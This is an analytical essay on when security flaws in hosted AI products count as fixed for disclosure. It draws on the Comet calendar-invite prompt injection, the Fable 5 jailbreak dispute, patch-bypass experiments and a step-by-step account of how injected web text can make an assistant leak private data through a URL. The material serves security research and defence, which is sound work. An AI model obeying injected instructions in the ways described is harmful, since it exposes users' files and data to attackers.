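# When a flaw in a hosted AI product counts as fixed for disclosure purposes

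## How disclosure deadlines work and what "fixed" can mean

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a security flaw privately to the product's vendor and publishes the details only after the vendor has fixed it or an agreed period has run out. The practice developed around software that people install on their own machines, and it suits hosted AI products less well. A hosted AI product runs on the vendor's servers, so users cannot inspect, keep or choose the version they use, and the vendor and the researcher can easily disagree about whether a flaw is fixed.

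Zenity, a security firm, and Perplexity, an AI company, ran into the problem in the winter of 2025–26. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* recounts that on 22 October 2025, Zenity told Perplexity that a calendar invitation could make the AI agent in its Comet browser read files on a user's computer and send the contents to an attacker. Perplexity rated the flaw critical. According to Zenity's timeline, which a repost of *PerplexedBrowser* on the MalwareTips forum reproduces, Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026 and asked Zenity to confirm it. Four days later, Zenity replied that the original attack no longer worked but that a slightly altered file address got past the patch. The 90-day deadline, counted from the first report, had passed a week earlier, so Zenity could have published, but it extended the deadline to 120 days. Perplexity shipped a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed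 on 13 February that it worked.

The flaw was fixed on 23 January if "fixed" means that the reported attack stopped working. If it means keeping the agent out of the file system, the date is 11 February, when the second patch restricted that access, according to TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files*. The 19-day difference mattered little because the two companies were cooperating. With a less patient researcher, it would have determined whether the attack became public while it still worked.

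### The deadline and its arithmetic

The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Its *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days from the report to make a patch available to users. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so a flaw patched on day 83 becomes public on day 113. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90.

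A vendor that can promise a patch within 14 days after the 90-day deadline may ask for a grace period, and publication then falls on day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline shrinks from 90 days to 7 and the grace period from 14 days to 3, but users still get 30 days to install a patch that arrives in time.

Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025) explains why it wanted a deadline. Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. (Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for that arrangement, but the term commonly also covers private reports with a deadline.) The deadline seems to have worked. Between February 2015, when grace periods began, and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace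 period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 unpatched.

Those figures come overwhelmingly from software whose fixes outsiders can examine. Project Zero's researchers can read a source-code patch or take apart an updated program, and they have several times found a vendor's first patch incomplete. Attackers study patches too, which is one reason Project Zero sees little point in withholding details for long after a patch is released. Nobody outside the vendor can read a change to a hosted AI product, so attackers learn less from it and researchers lose their best means of checking it.

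### What depends on the word

The notice that Project Zero sends with each report makes the publication date depend on whether "a fix for this issue is made available to users" before the deadline. The arithmetic can then pull either way. Without a fix, publication falls on day 90; with one, it falls 30 days after the fix. So a patch that counts as a fix before day 60 brings publication forward, and a patch after day 60 pushes it back. A vendor that ships a narrow patch on day 83, and persuades the researcher to accept it, has bought 23 days. (In 2020 Project Zero tried ignoring the fix date altogether, which takes this incentive away.)

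Permission to publish can also depend on whether a flaw counts as "fixed", because many researchers report flaws through a vendor's own programme and on its terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that 9 allow public disclosure, but researchers said the rules on it were unclear. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between researchers and vendors, treats the reporter's implied obligation as over once a vendor has assessed a report and declined to remediate the flaw. Project Zero similarly publishes the report with the status "WontFix". When a vendor claims to have fixed the flaw, the researcher may have permission to publish, but doing so gives attackers most of what they need if an altered attack still works.

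The definition of "fixed" can also affect what researchers are paid. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 40% run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports, while 36% have no public reporting channel. When an altered attack works after a patch, the researcher might earn a second reward if it counts as a new flaw, but might earn nothing if it shows that the vendor never fixed the first one.

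Users have the most at stake, but they have no update to install, so they usually learn that they were exposed, or still are, only if the vendor or the researcher announces it. In October 2025, the security firm LayerX reported one attack to the makers of several AI browsers and browser assistants. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* says that OpenAI's fix worked, Anthropic's patch did not fully stop the attack, and Perplexity closed the report without changing anything. All three vendors could have marked the report "closed" in their trackers, but only OpenAI's users were protected from the attack.

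### What the standards mean by a fix

The formal definitions don't fully settle when a flaw counts as fixed. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, defines a vulnerability as behaviour of a product or service that violates a security policy, written or unwritten (ISO, 2020). This definition suits AI products fairly well because it does not require a mistake in the code. Zenity, for instance, stressed that its attack used no traditional software bug and that Comet was operating within its intended capabilities.

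ISO/IEC 29147 defines remediation as a "change made to a product or service to remove or mitigate a vulnerability", and a note gives "fix" and "patch" as synonyms. By this definition, a change that only makes an attack harder can count as a fix. The companion standard on how vendors handle reports internally, ISO/IEC 30111, takes its terms from 29147 (ISO, 2019), so it doesn't narrow the definition. The definitions date from 2018, years before AI browsers were sold, and ISO (2018) lists that edition as current.

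CERT/CC is stricter. Its *Analysis and Remediation* uses the US Department of Defense's definitions, under which remediation removes the vulnerability and mitigation reduces its impact without removing it. The simplest example of mitigation it gives is advice to switch off an affected feature. CERT/CC regards mitigation as temporary in nearly all cases.

The glossary of the US standards agency NIST both equates remediation with mitigation and distinguishes between them. One definition in its *remediation* entry treats the two as the same. Another, from NIST's publication SP 800-216, defines remediation as neutralising or eliminating the vulnerability or the likelihood that someone exploits it. The *mitigation* entry, drawing on the same publication, describes a temporary reduction in impact or likelihood.

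Suppose a vendor installs a filter, a rule or separate model that blocks text classified as malicious, and it permanently cuts an attack's success rate from 10% to 1%. Under the ISO wording, the vendor has remediated the flaw. Under CERT/CC's wording, the vendor has at most mitigated it. Under SP 800-216, the filter is neither, because it is too partial to count as remediation and too lasting to count as mitigation. A vendor and a researcher can therefore each cite a respectable authority and still disagree, which is a good reason to define "fixed" in writing before the disclosure period starts.

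CERT/CC's *Vendor Vulnerability Response Process*, which counts providers of AI services as vendors, also gives advice that bears directly on the Comet case: "Do not just fix the proof-of-concept". A proof of concept is the working demonstration that comes with a report. Because a report often describes only one of several routes to a flaw, the guide advises vendors to find and repair the root cause. This is much harder to do in a language model than in ordinary code.

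### Fix ready and fix deployed

Even a complete fix protects nobody until it is running. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* separates "fix ready", when the vendor has a fix that someone could deploy, from "fix deployed", when the fix is in place on the affected systems. For installed software, weeks or months can pass between the two, because the public has to hear about the patch and then apply it. After the disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws, in 2018, members of the US Congress complained about this confusion, questioning whether companies had described patches as "in place" when they were only available. CERT/CC's *Deployment* records that the centre agreed with them about the terminology.

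The vendor of a hosted service both writes and deploys the fix, so the two happen almost together. Opera, for example, received a report of a flaw in its AI browser, Opera Neon. By Opera's own account, its automated system rejected the report as a placeholder, and staff noticed it only on 20 October 2025, one day before the researchers planned to publish. Opera asked them to wait and had a fix in production by 22:17 UTC that evening, less than 11 hours after staff found the report. About five hours later, the researchers confirmed that their demonstration no longer worked.

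This speed weakens the case for Project Zero's extra 30 days, which give users time to install a patch. It also makes it easy for a vendor to make a silent fix, a change that stops an attack but comes with no public notice or version number. CERT/CC observes that a hosted vendor can go straight from having a fix ready to deploying it without the public hearing of the flaw.

The two events do not merge completely, though. Longpre and colleagues point out that people use Anthropic's Claude in several model versions and modes, and through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. A vendor may have deployed a fix on only some of these routes. GitLab's *Vulnerability Management Definition* treats a flaw in software that customers install as fixed once a corrected version is available to them, but a flaw in an environment that GitLab hosts as fixed only after deployment.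 For an individual server or container, a new scan must also no longer detect the flaw. GitLab can require this because it has scanners that detect the flaws in question. Opera had no test that dependable. Before its fix, its staff could reproduce the attack in only 10% of attempts, so a few failed attempts afterwards would have been weak evidence that the fix worked.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

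Many reports about AI products concern one of two attacks. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an AI system reads as data but obeys as an instruction; the Comet invitation was an example. It is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's text as a single stream, with nothing to mark which is which (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. The user is typically the victim of a prompt injection but is the attacker in a jailbreak. In the vendor policies that deal with AI flaws, Piao and colleagues found prompt injection in scope 71% of the time and jailbreaks only 27%, so a vendor may reject a jailbreak report as out of scope before the question of a fix arises.

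No vendor has a general fix for prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. OpenAI has said that such flaws are "unlikely to ever" be fully solved in AI browsers, according to CyberScoop. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, told Fortune (2025) that adversarial testing catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying dynamic.

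If they are right, no vendor can meet CERT/CC's definition of remediation for prompt injection as a whole, but a vendor can close particular routes from an injected instruction to a harmful result. Perplexity did this when it blocked the agent from accessing the file system. A calendar invitation can probably still mislead Comet's agent, but the agent can no longer open the user's files by the route Zenity found.

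### Where a vendor can make the change

A vendor can try to stop an attack at several points in the product, and what an outsider sees of the result depends heavily on which point the vendor chooses.

| Place of the change | What the vendor does | What an outsider can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input or output filter | Adds a rule or a classifier that blocks text it judges malicious | A refusal or a cut-off answer, but not the rule or how far it reaches beyond the reported wording |
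| System prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text | Changed behaviour, unless someone manages to extract the prompt |
| Application code | Restricts what the model can open, load or send, whatever it outputs | An action that now fails every time; in an installed browser, perhaps some of the code |
| Model weights | Trains the model further or replaces it | Sometimes a new model name; otherwise a shift in answers, including on unrelated tasks |
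| Removal of a feature | Switches off the tool or data source that the attack used | The feature is gone |

Removing a feature is the easiest change to verify, but it takes the most away from users. A restriction in application code is the next easiest to verify because it is deterministic and holds whatever the model outputs. A researcher can look for a way around it without wondering whether the model happened to behave well on that attempt. Zenity did roughly this with Perplexity's first patch and found the gap within four days. The flaw can also be in the application code itself. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had got past ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode using HTML pop-ups, which are part of the application around the model.

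Changes to filters, system prompts and weights are much harder to tell apart from outside. If an attack that used to work now produces a polite refusal, the cause could be a new filter, a new line in the system prompt, a new model or chance. Occasionally a researcher can see the system prompt itself. Zenity extracted Comet's while preparing its attack, and someone who did that before and after a patch could compare the two versions. More often, researchers have only the vendor's description, which can lack detail. Opera wrote that it had deployed a preliminary fix and was considering a better separation of the user's request from web content, but it did not specify which part of the product it had changed. The researchers could confirm little more than that their own demonstration had stopped working.

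There are three main views on when a flaw in a hosted AI product should count as fixed. Some people consider it fixed when the reported attack stops working. Others want the vendor to remove the cause, or at least make the harmful effect impossible. A third group would publish on a set date, without first settling whether the flaw is fixed. The disagreement is mainly about five questions: whether blocking one attack also stops altered versions of it, whether an outsider can confirm a fix when outputs vary from run to run, whether an unannounced change or a new model closes a report, whether a variant restarts the disclosure deadline, and who should certify the fix.

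## The view that a flaw is fixed when the reported attack stops working

The main reason for calling a flaw fixed once the reported attack stops working is that a vendor's engineers need to know what to change and how to tell when they have succeeded. A researcher reports that a certain input causes a certain behaviour. The vendor reproduces the behaviour, changes something and tries the input again. If the attack fails, the vendor closes the report, and anyone who finds another attack can file a new one.

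Vendors seldom state this rule outright, but it fits how they run their bug bounties. It also fits how Anthropic got its Claude Fable 5 model back online in summer 2026, after the US government forced it to withdraw the model over a jailbreak.

### A task that can be finished

Bounty rules favour flaws that a vendor can reproduce and repair. Anthropic runs its main bounty through the bounty platform HackerOne and pays nothing for reports too vague to reproduce. OpenAI (2026) lists the kinds of AI flaw its Safety Bug Bounty covers, including prompt injections that work at least half the time. It may also reward unlisted flaws that offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

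Making a product immune to prompt injection or jailbreaks in general is not a well-defined task. No vendor has a general fix for prompt injection, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a reason to expect no general fix for jailbreaks either. A model learns from examples where to draw the line between answering and refusing, and no finite set of examples puts that line in exactly the right place everywhere.

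So if closing a report required general immunity, no report about either attack would ever close. Outsiders would then learn little from an "open" status, since it would cover both a vendor that had blocked the attack within a day and one that had ignored it. Deadlines would also lose some of their force, because a vendor that cannot finish in 90 days has less reason to hurry than one that can.

Vendors can also argue that a change to a hosted product can protect every user within hours, as Opera's did. Even critics such as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. Speed is a reason to deploy a filter, but it doesn't necessarily make the filter a fix. CERT/CC would call many such filters mitigations, and a vendor could deploy one on the first day and keep the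 report open.

### Defences in layers

Vendors also argue that no single safeguard has to be perfect. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It therefore tries to ensure that jailbreaks either unlock only a few answers or are very difficult to find, and it monitors use so that it can shut down attacks that succeed. To make this possible, it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it admits hurts customer relations. Under this approach, the vendor expects some jailbreaks to work and treats blocking them as routine maintenance.

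Layering safeguards is attractive because if three safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. Real safeguards are unlikely to fail fully independently, because wording that hides a harmful request from a filter may also hide it from the model.

An extra stage doesn't always give a vendor another chance to catch an attack. SC Media describes Fable 5's security filter as having two stages. The first checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and the second makes the final decision on what the first flags. The second stage can therefore reduce false alarms, but an attack that the first stage misses never reaches it. Additional protection has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's training to refuse and later monitoring.

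Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still hasn't reached anything dangerous. It calls this a safety margin. It distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which reach only into this margin or into ambiguous requests; narrow harmful ones; and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. It has run a bounty specifically for universal jailbreaks.

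Evidence is mixed on how hard universal jailbreaks are to find. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had spent over 1,700 hours on its defences without finding one. But in April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 in single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

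### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous requests.

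Researchers at Amazon soon got past the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) says they reported this to the US Commerce Department rather than to Anthropic. The case therefore did not begin as coordinated disclosure, although Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside investor.

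On 12 June the Commerce Department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose export controls on both models, according to a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). The order barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. CNAS says the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

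The two sides disagreed about how much there was to fix. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and repair its flaws. Every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

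Anthropic had given the security expert Katie Moussouris a copy of outside research on bypassing the safeguards, and she agreed with the company. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she describes the behaviour as routine work for defenders, who find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. Dozens of other practitioners signed an open letter against the controls.

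Anthropic changed the product anyway, training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

The 99% figure applies only to that one technique, not to all jailbreaks, and it does not measure how well the classifier handles altered versions of Amazon's prompts. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many attempts the figure is based on. Even a 1% failure rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying, because the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 63%. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help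 an attacker.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, tested the safeguards before the department lifted the controls. The Miami Herald article says that CAISI approved the new safeguards. Anthropic's account is less specific. It says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because that praise also covers the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed, it can't by itself establish that the new classifier closed the gap.

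Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for a limited set of US organisations, over 100 according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

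The government had decided only that Anthropic could offer the model again, not that the flaw was fixed for disclosure purposes or that Amazon's researchers could publish their technique. Besides the classifier, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to tell it promptly about serious jailbreaks. The case is still the most prominent example of a narrow block serving as a fix. The department had treated the jailbreak as a matter of national security, and 18 days later it allowed the model back with a filter aimed at one technique. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reported that Kessler called the restrictions a step towards objective standards for reviewing such models.

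### Ranking jailbreaks by severity

If vendors can't prevent every jailbreak, they need some way to decide which ones to deal with first. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

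| Axis | What raises the score |
| --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs less skill and effort to turn the technique into a working attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is easier to obtain, or already public |

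A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if no mitigation is likely soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another open finding. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration drawn from common tutorials is CJS-0.

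The scale doesn't define when a fix is complete. It has no threshold below which a vendor may close a report, and no rule for rescoring a jailbreak after a partial block. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but sets no deadline for finishing.

A jailbreak's level can fall without any change by the vendor. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe. Today the same output would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw, even though the model would be no better protected than before.

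Publication can raise the level, because a technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score once it is public. This is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it also lets a vendor cite the score when asking the researcher to stay silent.

The scale probably would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, because the two sides first needed to agree on the facts. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new and was CJS-0. If the technique opened up the model's full cyber abilities, it belonged near the top of the scale.

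### Google's reason for keeping jailbreaks out

Google instead concludes from the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks that they don't belong in a bug bounty. Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session from its bounty and pointed to a separate reporting channel for problems with content, but it did cover prompt injections that invisibly change a victim's account. When Google launched a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it again left jailbreaks out. SecurityWeek quotes its explanation that such a programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google thinks solving these issues takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", whereas a bug report is a request for a particular repair.

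Treating jailbreaks as long-term work makes it possible to finish the list of bugs, but it fits poorly with the view that a flaw is fixed when the reported attack stops working. If a jailbreak needs long-term work, blocking one prompt hasn't fixed it. Anthropic treats a reported technique as something it can deal with now, while Google seems to treat it as further evidence of a problem that will take years to solve.

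Barton-Cooper and Gleave, of the AI safety organisations MATS and FAR.AI, dispute that the work must take so long, because some methods let a vendor block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's in-product channels, where a user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement, can't track the report and can't explain the method that produced the answer. A researcher who reports a jailbreak this way has no open case to which a disclosure deadline could apply.

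### Narrow blocks and continued exposure

The main objection to this view is that a vendor can announce a fix while people remain exposed to the same weakness, as Comet's users were after Perplexity's first patch. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* makes the same criticism of the new Fable 5 classifier. Anthropic trained a filter to recognise the request but did not remove the model's ability to find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The article argues that a filter tuned to one known technique gives no protection against techniques that nobody has found yet.

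Vendors also benefit from a weak standard for what counts as fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that AI companies usually grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished rubrics, and decide for themselves how quickly to update their safeguards. Admitting that someone has found a universal jailbreak would embarrass a company that advertises how well its models resist attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside body to grade reports because the company that benefits from closing a report early is often the one that decides whether to close it.

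A closed report may not meet even the lenient standard. *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology news site iGuRu.gr, recounts the complaint of a researcher who had reported two jailbreaks of Claude. Anthropic marked them "resolved", but when he later retried one, the same prompts worked. He says the company did not answer his messages about it. The block may never have worked, a later change may have undone it, or the prompts may succeed only some of the time. In any of these cases, "resolved" did not mean that the reported attack had reliably and permanently stopped working.

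Anthropic answered the broader objection in its June statement, where it argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. That is a good argument against withdrawing a product, but it has much less force against a researcher who only wants the report to stay open, since the vendor can keep selling the product in the meantime.

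A better argument for narrow fixes is that broader ones disrupt more legitimate use. The new Fable 5 classifier was aimed at a single technique and still caught more harmless programming work. A much wider block would catch more, and removing the model's ability to find vulnerabilities would also take it away from the defenders Moussouris describes. When an attacker and a defender can make the same request, as with this kind of jailbreak, a narrow block plus monitoring may well be the best available choice. The argument is weaker for prompt injection. Hardly any user wants an agent to follow instructions in a stranger's calendar invitation, so a broader restriction can disrupt much less legitimate use.

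A vendor's publication rules give some indication of how much it trusts its own fixes. Anthropic lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company. Its bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is far more restrictive. Participants need express consent to disclose their findings, "even resolved ones", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. One reason for secrecy in that field is the risk that the same prompt works on another company's model. But if Anthropic is also concerned that a slightly altered prompt might still work on Claude, then "resolved" means only that the reported prompt no longer works.

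## The view that a flaw is fixed only when its cause or its harmful effect is removed

Critics of narrow fixes want vendors to do more than block the reported input. They draw much of their argument from conventional software, where attackers often return to flaws vendors have already patched.

### Correct and comprehensive patches

In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), Maddie Stone of Project Zero studied zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a patch. She calls a patch correct if it prevents all exploitation of the vulnerability. She calls it comprehensive if the vendor has applied it everywhere needed, so that it also stops variants, which are other inputs or routes that exploit the same weakness. A patch is complete only if it is both correct and comprehensive.

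One iOS patch for a memory flaw was not correct because Apple checked that a size was not too large but forgot to check that it was not too small. A Windows patch was not comprehensive, and attackers reached the same faulty operation in a printing component by sending a different type of message.

Six of the 24 zero-days that researchers caught attackers using in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Stone (2022) counted at least nine variants of previously patched flaws among 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022, and Google (2023) counted 17 among 41 for the whole year. Stone concluded that fuller patching and regression tests, which check that an old flaw has not come back, could have prevented at least half of the 18. In two cases, a later change had undone the vendor's fix for the original flaw.

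These counts cover only successful attacks, so they don't measure what share of all patches is incomplete. They do suggest that a recent patch is a good place for an attacker to look for the next flaw.

### Attacking each patch as soon as it passes

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, tried to find out how often a patch that passes its own test can still be bypassed. Their motivating example is a library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the library's maintainers added a check that each file's destination path began with the folder's path. This stopped the reported attack but still allowed files into a neighbouring folder whose name began with the chosen folder's name. The maintainers closed that gap in 2025.

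The P2Patch system has two AI agents and a referee. One agent, the exploiter, receives a description of a known flaw, without its name or official fix, and writes a working attack. The other, the patcher, edits the program until the attack fails. The exploiter then attacks the patched program, for up to four rounds, and the final patch has to block every attack the exploiter found.

An ordinary program, rather than either agent, runs the attack and determines whether it worked. It records the result as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. "Inconclusive" covers time-outs and broken test setups, which could otherwise be mistaken for a successful patch.

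In 41 of 101 runs, the exploiter got past a patch that had blocked the original attack. Its success rate did not fall steadily in later rounds. It was 41% in the first, 37% in the second, and about half in the third and fourth, although only 15 runs reached the third and 8 reached the fourth.

Iranmanesh and colleagues also tested the final patches against attacks that people had written separately and neither agent had seen. On average, the patches blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official fix blocks, compared with 78.1% for patches that an agent wrote in a single pass. The extra rounds helped, but patches that survived them often still had gaps. The extra rounds also raised the average cost per flaw from $0.45 to $2.09, which is still very cheap.

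The 41% is an upper bound on the share of runs with a new attack route, because the referee could not tell a new route from a re-encoding of the old one. That difference hardly matters to a user who is still exposed. A more serious limitation is that a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the patches, so the figure does not measure how well vendors' engineers fix flaws. But for 40 of the 101 flaws, people wrote at least one attack that still worked after the official fix.

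A second experiment found a lower rate. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* that after an AI agent had stopped one exploit, another succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%). The intervals were not independent, and some included unfinished repairs. Even so, both experiments give good reason not to close a report just because its demonstration has stopped working.

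### Exploits and vulnerabilities in a language model

Researchers applied the same distinction to a hosted AI product in 2023. They found that a simple, repetitive request made ChatGPT depart from its usual behaviour and print text it had memorised during training, including a real email address and phone number. They extracted several megabytes of this text for about $200. They gave OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published it on 28 November, after the standard 90-day disclosure period.

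The web page *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could attack, from an exploit, which is an attack that uses the flaw. A vendor could easily stop the exploit described there by filtering out the requests it uses or training the model to refuse them. The vulnerabilities would remain, because the model would still have memorised its training data and could still depart from its trained behaviour. Very different exploits might extract the same data.

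That concern proved reasonable. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, 2025) recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models using two attacks that undo a model's safety training.

The 2023 researchers explained their point with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs as a command. A firewall that drops any request containing a particular dangerous command stops one version of the attack, but the attacker can get the same result in other ways. The fix is to write the application so that the database never treats user input as a command.

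### A cause that vendors cannot remove

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that programmers can eliminate SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them, but a language model has no such boundary. He warns buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection.

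OpenAI also expects prompt injection to persist. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares it to scams aimed at people, which never go away entirely. The company trained an AI attacker to look for new injections against Atlas, its AI browser, and then trained the browser's agent to resist what the attacker found. OpenAI expects this to make attacks harder and more expensive, but says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult.

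OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes the comparison with scams further. The most effective attacks now resemble ordinary business messages with a false story, rather than blunt orders to the model, so a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context it would need.

Supporters of narrow fixes can therefore fairly object to a rule that requires vendors to remove the cause. The usual reply is that vendors can remove the harmful effect instead. David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a component with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. On this view, the model can always be confused, so the designer should limit what it can do, using safeguards in ordinary code. OpenAI similarly reasons that an attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the model, and a sink, meaning an action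 that is dangerous in the wrong hands. A vendor that can't close every source may still be able to guard the sink.

### One attack and three defences

Suppose a user asks an assistant that can read their email to summarise a web page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how such a request can leak private data:

1. The page contains text, written by an attacker, that tells the assistant to load a certain web address and to include something private in it.
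2. The model takes the text for part of its task and composes the address.
3. The application loads the address, perhaps as an image in the answer, so the user doesn't have to click anything.
4. The attacker's server logs the address, as web servers routinely do, and the attacker reads the private data in the log.

A filter can act at step 1 by detecting the malicious text. It barely disrupts users if it rarely blocks harmless pages. But an attacker can keep rephrasing the text, and OpenAI says that such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks.

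Some evidence favours filters. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave AI agents a fake secret and a web page designed to extract it. A dedicated detector flagged all the reworded attacks and raised no false alarms. However, they had designed the rewordings to mislead the agent, and an attacker who knew about the detector would presumably try to mislead it too. A different filter, which searched outgoing messages for the secret, failed completely when the agent encoded the secret in a way the filter was not designed to detect.

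Training can act at step 2, by teaching the model to ignore the attacker's text. OpenAI says most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of fail for this reason. But training works only some of the time, and its success can depend heavily on wording. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 succeeded in half of OpenAI's tests.

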